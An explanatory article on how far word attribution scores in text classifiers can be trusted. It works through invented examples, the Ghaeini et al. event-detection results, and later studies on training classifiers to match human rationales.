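# Whether highlighted words guarantee a correct prediction: how far attribution scores can be trusted in text classifiers

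## What a word's attribution score says about a prediction

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Attribution methods take a finished prediction and give each word in the text an attribution score for its influence on the classifier's output. Software usually displays these scores as coloured highlights, and readers are inclined to trust a prediction when the highlighted word is the one they would have picked.

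Highlights on the right words do not guarantee a correct prediction. An attribution score describes how one word influenced the output. Whether the prediction is correct depends on the whole output and on a label that people gave the text without consulting the model. Across many texts, predictions with good highlights may still be correct more often than those with bad highlights, but only experiments can show whether they are.

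### From the text to the answer

Suppose a classifier that should answer 1 if a text mentions an attack and 0 if it does not is given the headline "Troops close bombed bridges". The classifier first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words in its vocabulary. Here, each of the four words is one token. The classifier then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it, and uses the embeddings to compute a logit, a raw class score that can take any value.

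The sigmoid function then turns the logit *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, so if the decision threshold is 0.5, the classifier predicts 1 when the logit is above zero and 0 when it is below. The prediction is correct if it equals the gold label, which is the label recorded as correct in the dataset, usually because annotators chose it. None of the earlier steps use the gold label.

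Suppose the classifier is linear: it adds a constant and one fixed weight for each word. The numbers here are invented.

| Part of the sum | Contribution to the logit of class 1 |
|---|---|
| constant | −1.5 |
| "bombed" | +1.8 |
| "troops" | +0.3 |
| "close" | −0.4 |
| "bridges" | −0.5 |
| **logit** | **−0.3** |

A logit of −0.3 is a probability of 0.43, so the classifier predicts class 0, no attack. Yet "bombed", the word any annotator would underline, has by far the largest score, and it supports class 1. If the gold label is 1, the prediction is wrong even though the right word is highlighted. The highlight is accurate, since "bombed" does add 1.8 to the logit, but this only raises the probability from 0.11 to 0.43, which is still below the 0.5 needed to predict an attack.

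Deleting the most salient word, "bombed", leaves the classifier's prediction at 0. Deleting "bridges", which scores only −0.5, raises the logit to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55, which changes the prediction to 1.

The prediction can become correct without any change to the four word scores. If the threshold is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the same probability of 0.43 yields the answer 1, which is correct. Alternatively, the threshold could stay at 0.5 while the annotation guidelines count a headline only if the attack itself is the news. The news here is the closure of some bridges, so the gold label would be 0 and the original answer would be correct. No rule based only on the word scores can tell these cases apart, because the scores are the same in all of them.

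The scores do obey a strict piece of bookkeeping. They sum to 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.2. The logit of the full text is −0.3, the logit of an empty text is the constant, −1.5, and the difference is 1.2 as well. The empty text serves here as the baseline input, the neutral input against which a method measures what the words contribute; *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as a typical baseline for sentiment classifiers. The general property is called completeness. For an input *x*, a baseline *b* and a model output *f*,

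$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(b).$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of a score their meaning. In the example, a score of +1.8 means 1.8 units of logit. But completeness only accounts for the difference between the baseline's logit and the output, so the scores don't show the baseline's logit itself or the decision threshold. A reader who sees four highlighted words with a net score of +1.2 sees support for class 1. The baseline's logit of −1.5 outweighs that support, but no highlight can show it because it doesn't belong to any word.

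The constant can also produce the reverse case, in which the prediction is correct but the words on balance count against it. For example, a review classifier might have a constant of +0.4, with class 1 meaning "positive". If the whole review is "Slow burn", and "slow" scores −0.2 and "burn" +0.1, the logit is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57. The classifier predicts "positive", even though the two words together lowered the probability from the 0.60 that an empty review would get. If the reviewer meant the phrase as praise, that prediction is correct.

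A constant of this kind often reflects the share of positive reviews in the training data, and falling back on that base rate is sensible when two words carry little information. But the correct answer is no evidence that the classifier understood the phrase, because it would have given the same answer to almost any short, lukewarm text.

### How the methods compute a score

In a linear classifier, the weights provide a list of word scores. A neural network has no such list because a word's effect depends on the words around it, and attribution methods are different ways of producing one anyway. In the formulas below, *f* is the logit of the class being explained, and *x_ij* is the *j*-th of the *d* numbers in the embedding of word *i*.

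**Gradient saliency** uses derivatives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, were early to apply first derivatives to words. Since each word has *d* derivatives, one for each number in its embedding, someone has to decide how to merge them. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, add them up; others take the L2 norm, the length of the vector that the derivatives form:

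$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^{2}}$$

A positive sum means that raising every number in the embedding by the same tiny amount would raise the logit. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit could change as the embedding moves in any direction. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Both versions measure how sensitive the logit is to a small change in the embedding, not how much the word contributed.

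The attack classifier shows how much those two can differ. If each word has an embedding of two numbers and the classifier adds twice the first number plus the second, then "bombed" at (0.8, 0.2) contributes 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, as before. Suitable pairs reproduce the other three contributions. The derivatives are 2 and 1 for every word, so all four words have a summed score of 3 and an L2 score of 2.24. Gradient saliency therefore does not single out any word, even though one word dominates the classifier.

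**Gradient times input** repairs this by multiplying each derivative by the number it belongs to:

$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

For the attack classifier, which is linear, gradient times input returns exactly +1.8, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, gradient times input satisfies completeness only for linear models.

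**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, satisfies it for nonlinear networks too. The method starts at the baseline *b*, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the derivatives it meets on the way. It then multiplies each average by the distance travelled:

$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-b_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

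Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives the total change between its ends. In practice, a program approximates this integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise developers to check that it does. Their baseline for text sets every embedding to zero. They concede that no real text produces such an input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

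**LIME** needs no derivatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random subsets of words from the text, record the classifier's output for each mutilated copy, and fit a small linear model to the results, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original. Write *z_i* = 1 if word *i* is still present in a copy and 0 if it is gone, and π(*z*) for the weight of that copy. The scores are the coefficients *w_i* that minimise

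$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

with a cap on how many words may have a coefficient other than zero. The result is a linear stand-in for the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. Ribeiro and colleagues fit it to probabilities. One can fit it to logits instead, and for the attack classifier, with no cap, that recovers the weights exactly. But as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the coefficients then describe changes in the logit, which stand further from the model's final decision than probabilities do.

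**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Let *N* be the set of the text's *n* words and *v(S)* the output when only the words in *S* are present. Then

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

If the words are added to the baseline one at a time, the score of word *i* is the change in the output when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that this is the only additive score with a short list of desirable properties, including completeness. Computing it exactly takes 2^*n* evaluations for *n* words, so programs estimate it by sampling when a text is longer than about twenty words.

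For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee reduce the formula to the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The attack classifier's scores again equal its weights when measured against the empty text, but not when measured against the average text. If "troops" occurs in 40% of texts, its score falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, even though the model and the headline are the same.

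Four of the five methods can be made to agree exactly on a linear classifier, but they can contradict one another on a real network. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how four methods score the words of one movie-review sentence classified by BERT, a standard language network at the time. The name "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the L2 norm of the gradient, a middling one from integrated gradients, and the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME. A developer who suspects that the model relies on actors' names could therefore cite the same sentence as evidence for or against the suspicion, depending on the method. Sarpong and Commey hold that such disagreements mostly come from the methods making different comparisons, and need not mean that any method has miscalculated. That seems right, but it does little to help someone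 with a single attribution map decide whether to believe the prediction.

### What nonlinear models add

In a linear classifier, a word contributes the same amount whatever the other words are, but in a neural network its contribution depends on them, and negation is the obvious case. Suppose a sentiment model gives the logit 0 to an empty text, +2.0 to "good", −0.2 to "not", and −1.5 to "not good". If "good" is added first, it raises the logit by 2.0; if it is added after "not", it lowers the logit by 1.3. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.35, and that of "not" is −1.85. These values sum to −1.5, the logit for "not good". Yet the map shows "good" as mild evidence for a positive review, even though adding it after "not" made the output more negative, because the average also includes the effect of "good" alone, which was not the input.

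Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, does not address interactions between features. Sarpong and Commey show how arbitrary the division of credit can be, using a model that multiplies two features, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, although both results satisfy completeness.

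Saturation is a separate problem for methods that use only the derivative at the input. When a text already contains plenty of evidence for a prediction, a little more or less may barely change the network's output, so a correct prediction can seem to lack support because the evidence for it is so strong. Sarpong and Commey use the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*), which rises from 0 to 0.993 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at *x* = 1. Gradient saliency would therefore rate *x* as nearly irrelevant, even though *x* is the sole cause of the output. Integrated gradients, which also includes the steep early part of the path, returns the full 0.993.

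With more than two classes, a word can support one class and support another even more. Suppose a model chooses between "attack", "accident" and "neither", and the word "explosion" adds 1.5 to the logit of "attack" and 1.9 to that of "accident". A map for "attack" correctly shows "explosion" in a strong colour, even though the word raises the logit of "accident" more. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues set it up, explains each class separately, so neither class's map shows this comparison. Contrastive scores show it by explaining the difference between the two logits.

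*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) spells out the usual convention, which is to explain the logit of the class that the model predicted. For the headline about the bridges, that is class 0, whose logit is +0.3, so every sign in the table flips. "Bombed" now scores −1.8 and is the strongest evidence against the answer. A reader of a map with signs would notice the conflict and might well check the prediction. A reader of a map made with the L2 norm or absolute values sees one bright word next to the answer "no attack" and will probably take it for the reason. Explaining the gold label's class instead would show "bombed" as support, but for an answer the classifier did not give. Outside a test set, nobody has the gold label anyway.

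### Correct, faithful, plausible

Much of the confusion about highlights comes from conflating correctness, faithfulness and plausibility. A prediction is correct if it matches the gold label. Faithfulness and plausibility are properties of the explanation, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the now standard account of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

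The attack classifier's table of weights is perfectly faithful, since the weights are the model. It is also plausible, because "bombed" ranks highest, but the prediction is still wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that one ought to be able to interpret incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels, because those labels introduce human ideas of what the model should have done.

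They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the more plausible-looking maps, and their decisions improve, even though the maps have nothing to do with how the model works. So highlights that help users spot errors do not necessarily show which words influenced the model. The danger they stress is that a judge may mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a recidivism prediction for the model's actual grounds.

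People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but they can't judge its faithfulness that way, because they would have to know already what the model was doing. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that no method would ever be faithful without exception, and that researchers should aim to say how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

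A reader who compares highlights with her own sense of the text is checking whether the salient words include the contributory words. Ghaeini and colleagues use that term for words that annotators, or a rule used in their place, have marked as positive evidence for the gold label. A match shows that the highlights are plausible. Since the prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the highlights match, there are four possible cases.

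| | Contributory words are salient | Contributory words are not salient |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction correct** | The evidence a person would cite had influence and the answer is right. The constant or another word may still have decided it. | The answer rests on a shortcut, on the constant, or on evidence that the method or the annotators missed ("Slow burn"). |
| **Prediction wrong** | The evidence had influence, but other words, the constant, the threshold or a rival class outweighed it ("Troops close bombed bridges"). | The model made little use of the evidence, or the method failed to register the use it made. |

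When a correct answer lacks support, people usually fear that the classifier used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy would not have held if the header format had changed. In a smaller case, the question classifier of Sundararajan and colleagues treated the name "charles" as a sign that a question called for a yes-or-no answer.

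Here the highlights were useful because they gave reason to doubt the classifier on future texts, even though most of its predictions on the current texts were right. That judgement is about the model's reasons, and it relies on the map being at least roughly faithful to them. If an annotator had marked "eastwood" as a contributory word, switching between the L2 norm and LIME would have moved the same prediction from one column of the table to the other.

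The right-hand column also needs care because some classes have no contributory words. When a sentence mentions no event, Ghaeini and colleagues mark none of its words, because "no event" is the right label when nothing in the sentence indicates one. The attack classifier handles such texts through its constant. A weather report full of words with weights near zero gets a probability of about 0.18, so the classifier correctly answers 0 even though no word supports that answer.

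## An event detector that highlights the right words and still answers wrongly

The headline about the bombed bridges is invented, but a real dataset contains a very similar sentence. In 2019, Ghaeini and colleagues trained two small neural networks to detect whether a sentence mentions an event, and tested both on "U.S. aircraft bombed Iraqi tanks holding bridges close to the city". In both networks, "bombed" had a high attribution score for the answer "event", yet both predicted that there was no event.

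The two networks had the same design and differed only in their training. The label-trained network learned from the gold labels alone. For the saliency-trained network, Ghaeini and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever a contributory word had a negative score. The saliency-trained network still missed almost a quarter of the events on one of the datasets, whereas it would hardly ever have missed one if highlights on the right words guaranteed a correct answer.

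### The task and the penalty

The sentences come from ACE 2005 and Rich ERE 2015, two collections in which annotators marked events and their triggers, the words that most directly express an event, such as "attack" or "trial". The usual task is to find each event and name its type. Ghaeini and colleagues reduced this to a yes-or-no question, whether a sentence contains an event, with gold label 1 for yes. They used the triggers as the contributory words, but nobody had asked the annotators which words justified a yes, so the triggers only approximate those words.

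A second task uses children's books. The network receives a question with a blank, along with one sentence from the story, and predicts whether the sentence contains the missing word. The missing word is the contributory word. It is a name in one version of the task, CBT-NE, and a common noun in the other, CBT-CN.

The event network is a convolutional network, which processes text through short sliding windows. It looks up an embedding of 300 numbers for each word, passes windows of three and five words along the sentence, and merges the results into 300 new numbers per word. It then takes the largest value in each of the 300 positions across all words, and the largest value for each word. A final layer turns these two sets of values into an answer. The network for the book questions is nearly the same but has a second branch for the question.

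For a sentence of *n* words, training minimises

$$C = L+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\;-Z_i\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)$$

where *L* is the usual loss for a wrong answer, *Z_i* is 1 for a contributory word and 0 for any other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The inner sum is the summed version of gradient saliency. If it is positive for a contributory word, the penalty is zero; if it is negative, the penalty grows with its size. Ghaeini and colleagues apply the same rule at two later stages of the network, to the grid of 300 numbers per word and to the summary with one number per word.

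This penalty is easy to avoid because a contributory word's gradient only has to be slightly above zero, and the words outside the annotation may have gradients of any size. Sentences without an event have no contributory words, so the penalty doesn't apply to them and the network learns from their labels alone.

Two years earlier, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had penalised explanations from the opposite side. Their annotations mark the inputs that should *not* matter, and training shrinks the gradients there. For one example, the added term is

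$$\lambda_1\sum_{d}\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2$$

where *A_d* is 1 if input number *d* should be irrelevant, and ŷ_*k* is the probability of class *k*. Ross and colleagues considered asking for large gradients at the relevant inputs instead, but rejected the idea for two reasons. In many models the gradient at a relevant input ought to be small when the example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. Ghaeini and colleagues reply that in text it is often unrealistic to call any word completely irrelevant, even a stop word such as "the", whereas people can easily point to words that support a class. By asking only for a positive sign, they also avoid having to choose a size.

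### Twenty-three sentences

The paper's appendix shows 23 sentences from ACE and ERE with the six most salient words for each network. Every sentence contains an event, so the correct answer is always 1. The table follows the paper's description of the highlights.

| Sentences | Label-trained: triggers salient? | Label-trained: answer | Saliency-trained: triggers salient? | Saliency-trained: answer |
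|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | mostly not | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 8–11 | yes | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 12–14 | no | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 15–18 | yes | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 19–21 | no | 1 | not stated | 0 |
| 22 | yes | 1 | no | 0 |
| 23 | yes | 0 | no | 0 |

In sentences 12 to 14, the label-trained network predicts 0 without highlighting "divorce", "execution" or "testified", while the saliency-trained network highlights these words and correctly predicts 1. Taken alone, these three examples suggest that highlighting the right words leads to a correct prediction.

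Sentences 15 to 18 refute that conclusion. Both networks give high scores to the triggers "bombed", "executed", "resignation" and "purchasing", yet output 0 for all four sentences. Ghaeini and colleagues infer that high saliency for important words does not guarantee a positive prediction. As with the invented headline, something outweighed the trigger, but they do not identify it in any of the four sentences.

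The gold label is debatable for two of the four sentences. Sentence 16, "However, no blasphemy convict has ever been executed in the country", means that no such execution took place. Sentence 18 is a question about what rights 18-year-olds lack "aside from purchasing alcohol", and it refers to no particular purchase. An ordinary reader might well answer 0 to both, but the label is 1 because the dataset marks a trigger in each. A debatable label does not explain the error on the sentence about the bombed tanks.

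The saliency-trained network is inconsistent on such triggers too. It predicts 1 for "The state's execution record has often been criticized" and 0 for the sentence about blasphemy convicts, although it highlights the word for the killing in both. Checking whether that word is highlighted would therefore not show which prediction is correct.

A place among the top six can also mean little in a short sentence. Sentence 17, "Gul's resignation had been long expected", has about eight tokens, counting the possessive ending and the full stop, so six highlights cover most of it whatever the network does. The sentence about the tanks has about twelve tokens, so the high rank of "bombed" is more informative.

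In sentences 19 to 21, only the label-trained network answers correctly, and it doesn't highlight the triggers. In one of them, "I am a Christian as is my ex husband yet we are divorced", the triggers are "ex" and "divorced". Ghaeini and colleagues call these correct predictions unreliable because the explanation does not support them. That is a fair warning about how the network might do on similar sentences, but the network they prefer gets these three wrong.

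In sentences 22 and 23, the saliency-trained network highlights none of the triggers and predicts 0. The label-trained network highlights the triggers in both sentences but predicts correctly only for sentence 22, where a man testifies that he ran towards a pulpit and followed some men outside. In sentence 23, it highlights "note", which refers to a written message admonishing two people, but still predicts 0.

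Across the table's sentences, the label-trained network is right on 5 of the 10 in which it highlights the triggers and, oddly, on 10 of the 13 in which it mostly does not. These counts aren't reliable as rates, because the authors chose the sentences to illustrate types of behaviour. But the five wrong answers with the triggers highlighted are enough to show that highlighting the right words doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

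### The same result across whole datasets

Ghaeini and colleagues also measured how often the contributory words had a positive score. With *G_i* for the summed gradient of word *i*, their saliency accuracy is

$$s_{acc}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[Z_iG_i>0]}{\sum_i Z_i}$$

that is, the percentage of contributory words whose gradient is positive. The next table sets it beside precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of sentences with gold label 1 that get a "yes".

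| Dataset | Training | Saliency accuracy (words) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | labels only | 61.60 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| ACE | with saliency penalty | 99.26 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| ERE | labels only | 51.62 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| ERE | with saliency penalty | 99.77 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| CBT-NE | labels only | 52.32 | 55.6 | 76.3 | 75.5 |
| CBT-NE | with saliency penalty | 98.17 | 57.2 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
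| CBT-CN | labels only | 47.78 | 47.4 | 39.0 | 77.3 |
| CBT-CN | with saliency penalty | 99.13 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 77.7 |

After training with the penalty, the contributory words almost always have the right sign, but performance changes little. On ACE, saliency accuracy rises by 38 points and accuracy by 2.5, while recall falls. On CBT-CN, 99.13% of the missing words have a positive score, but the network still fails to recognise 61% of the sentences that contain one.

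The label-trained networks have a saliency accuracy of 51.62% on ERE, about chance, yet they detect 86.6% of the sentences with events. A positive score on the trigger was evidently not necessary for a correct answer either.

How comparable these figures are depends on whether they describe the same sentences, and the paper never states which data the saliency accuracy comes from. It is probably the test set, or else a development set whose size the paper does not give. The paper reports six saliency accuracies for ACE, covering two networks at three stages, and all six match whole-number fractions of 539 to two decimal places. For example, 99.26% is 535 out of 539. A total that small would be unlikely to fit all six by accident, so the accuracies were probably computed over 539 triggers. The training set has far more triggers than that, since it has about 3,200 sentences with an event, each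 with at least one trigger. The test set has 293 such sentences, so 539 triggers would average just under two per sentence.

If they do come from the test set, we can calculate a minimum number of failures. A recall of 76.1% means that the saliency-trained network found 223 of the 293 event sentences and missed 70. Only 4 of the 539 triggers lacked a positive score, so they can account for at most 4 of those misses. In at least 66 sentences, more than a fifth of those with an event, the network gave every trigger a positive score and still answered wrongly. This is much stronger evidence than sentences 15 to 18, because nobody chose the 66. It is also slightly different evidence, since a positive score is not necessarily a high one.

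The accuracy column is consistent with the precision, recall and number of test sentences for ACE and ERE, but not for the two book datasets. For those, calculating accuracy from the same figures gives the label-trained networks about 85% and 88%, while the paper reports 75.5% and 77.3%. The paper does not explain the difference, so precision and recall are safer to use for the book datasets.

Ghaeini and colleagues repeat the saliency measurement deeper in the network, and on ACE the improvement fades. In the grid of 300 numbers per word, saliency accuracy rises from 66.05% to 77.92%. In the summary with one number per word, just before the final layer, it rises only from 63.27% to 65.49%. A map of the word scores would therefore look almost perfect even though about a third of the trigger positions still counted in the wrong direction or not at all just before the final layer. On CBT-CN,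 the penalty raised saliency accuracy at every stage, reaching 97.06% at the last, but recall did not improve on that dataset either.

### Taking the triggers away

Ghaeini and colleagues also deleted the contributory words and measured how many correct "yes" answers remained, because a positive gradient does not show how much a network depends on a word.

| Dataset | Training | Recall before | Recall after | Relative fall |
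|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | labels only | 77.5 | 52.2 | 32.6% |
| ACE | with saliency penalty | 76.1 | 45.0 | 40.9% |
| ERE | labels only | 86.6 | 73.2 | 15.4% |
| ERE | with saliency penalty | 87.3 | 70.6 | 19.1% |
| CBT-NE | labels only | 76.3 | 30.2 | 60.4% |
| CBT-NE | with saliency penalty | 74.5 | 28.5 | 61.8% |
| CBT-CN | labels only | 39.0 | 16.6 | 57.4% |
| CBT-CN | with saliency penalty | 38.9 | 15.4 | 60.4% |

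The fall is larger for the saliency-trained network on all four datasets, so the penalty did change what the network relies on. But the change is modest next to the jump in saliency accuracy. On CBT-NE, saliency accuracy rose from 52% to 98%, while the relative fall grew only from 60.4% to 61.8%. The label-trained network already depended heavily on the missing word, even though the sign of its gradient at that word was close to random. This suggests the sign of a summed gradient was a poor guide to how much the network depends on a word.

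Many correct answers also stay the same when the word that was supposed to justify them is removed. On ERE, the saliency-trained network still says "event" for 70.6% of the event sentences after every trigger is removed. Ghaeini and colleagues explain that other words in a sentence often relate to the event, which is reasonable, since a sentence with "trial" removed may still contain "court". That explanation doesn't work for the book questions in CBT-NE, which ask whether a sentence contains the missing word. Once that word is removed from the sentence, the correct answer is no, but the network still answers yes for 28.5% of those sentences.

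Deletion also has a weakness, because it leaves broken sentences of a kind that was not in the network's training data. A later section on deletion tests covers this.

### Is the saliency-trained network more reliable?

Ghaeini and colleagues' better argument for saliency training is precision, which rose on all four datasets. On the ACE test set, the label-trained network gave 227 correct "yes" answers and 117 false alarms, while the saliency-trained one gave 223 and 95. The saliency-trained network missed 4 more events but raised 22 fewer false alarms, so it classified 18 more of the 714 sentences correctly. A one-sided McNemar test, which compares two classifiers on the items where they disagree, gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.04 across the four datasets.

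That gain could have a cause other than better reasons. A network that makes fewer positive predictions will usually gain precision and lose recall, which is the pattern on ACE and both book datasets. Raising the decision threshold of the label-trained network might have had a similar effect, but the paper does not compare the networks at equal recall. F1, which combines precision and recall, did rise everywhere, though only by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The paper also gives a single result for each setting, so it does not show how much the scores would vary with different random starting weights.

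The paper's other argument comes from sentences 22 and 23, where the saliency-trained network does not highlight the triggers and does not answer 1, so a "yes" from this network might at least come with proper support. Two sentences are very little evidence. A reader who wants to trust a "yes" also needs to know about false alarms, and none can appear here because all 23 displayed sentences contain an event. The paper does not show which words the network highlighted in its 95 false alarms on ACE. If they included plausible triggers, the highlights would have made those wrong answers more convincing.

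Saliency accuracy is also inconclusive because it checks only the gradient's sign. A trigger with a tiny positive gradient passes, even when every other word in the sentence has a larger one. Summed gradients have also done badly at finding the words that drive BERT's answers, as the section on planted cues describes. The paper does provide solid enough evidence that the penalty made the network somewhat more dependent on the triggers and somewhat less prone to false alarms, though the network still missed a large share of the events.

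### Later attempts to train on human rationales

Researchers now call the words that annotators mark as evidence a rationale, and training a classifier to match them explanation regularisation. The method has a clear purpose when someone knows which shortcut the classifier has learned. Ross and colleagues created such a case by adding a grey patch to one corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on a test without patches. They report that penalising the gradients at the patches overcame the problem. The annotations provided information that the labels could not, and using it improved the network's test accuracy.

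Ordinary text datasets offer no such patch, and giving up a shortcut brings no reward if it works as well in the test set as in the training set. That may be why gains within the training domain have remained small. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts labelled as normal, offensive or hateful. They steered the attention weights, which set how much each word feeds into the next step, towards the words that annotators had marked. Overlap with the annotators' words, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.130 to 0.539. Accuracy rose from 0.690 to 0.696, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.007 across five training runs.

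The most accurate system in the comparison, an earlier method that trains BERT to predict hidden parts of the rationale, reached an accuracy of 0.704 with an overlap of only 0.141. Closer agreement with people led the network to miss fewer toxic posts that mentioned a social group, but made it worse at distinguishing toxic from normal posts among all those that mentioned one.

Training a classifier to highlight the right words does not always make it more accurate. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training towards the words that most annotators chose with training towards randomly sampled words, using the method of Eilertsen and colleagues. On HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments about politicians, both gave an accuracy of 0.904, although overlap with the human rationales was much lower with random words (0.373 against 0.716).

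On HateXplain, random words did lower accuracy, from 0.696 to 0.659. Oddly, they also slightly raised the overlap score, from 0.539 to 0.557, so the network that matched better was less accurate. Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed, which makes small differences hard to interpret, but the accuracy gap of 0.037 is about five times the run-to-run deviation that Eilertsen and colleagues measured for the method.

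Results are similarly uneven across a wider range of tasks. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) steered the attention of four models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 classification tasks, with three runs for each combination. Average performance improved on six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. The improvement was consistent across resampled runs in 83% of those cases for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. In total, performance improved consistently in 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

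Rationales also take time that annotators could spend on labels. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) classified pathology reports by cancer site and added 96,679 rationales to the training data as separate short texts. Accuracy rose from 0.885 to 0.888. When they instead added the same number of ordinary labelled reports, it reached 0.903. Reports are much longer than rationales, so they added far more content, but Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports when accuracy is the goal.

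The case for rationales is stronger on texts that differ from the training data, where a learned shortcut may stop working. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found, over two tasks and six datasets, that training on rationales had little effect within the training domain but brought large gains outside it. Judged by performance on unfamiliar data, which Metzner and colleagues did not test, they also found rationales a better use of annotators' time than extra labels. In one result from Kamp and colleagues that fits this pattern, rationales raised BERT's F1 by 14% when it had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data, against 1% on familiar topics. But ModernBERT did not gain on the unfamiliar topics, and Pythia and GPT-Neo did not gain on either kind. Deliberate attacks are a harder test, and training on rationales does not guarantee better resistance to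 them, according to *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022).

Even where accuracy improves, the classifier may not have begun to rely on the rationale. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, which covers a group of methods in which they include that of Ghaeini and colleagues. They trained a BERT-type network on short movie-review excerpts, steering its top-layer attention towards the rationales, and then examined it with attribution methods not used in training. Agreement with the rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 100 when measured by the steered attention weights, but only from 57.5 to 57.8 when measured by DecompX, a method that follows each word's contribution through all the layers. The network had learned to produce the right attention pattern in its top layer while the rest of its computation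 stayed much the same. Its average F1 on full-length movie reviews still rose from 91.0 to 93.1 over 15 runs, largely because fewer runs turned out badly.

Ferreira and colleagues then required close agreement with the rationales under a measure that combines the attention weights of all the layers, which is harder to satisfy superficially. This time, agreement measured by DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3, so the network was relying more on the words that people had marked. F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the familiar excerpts and from 91.0 to 89.6 on the full-length reviews. Using gradient times input for the same purpose lowered F1 on the full-length reviews further, to an average of 75.8, with large differences between runs.

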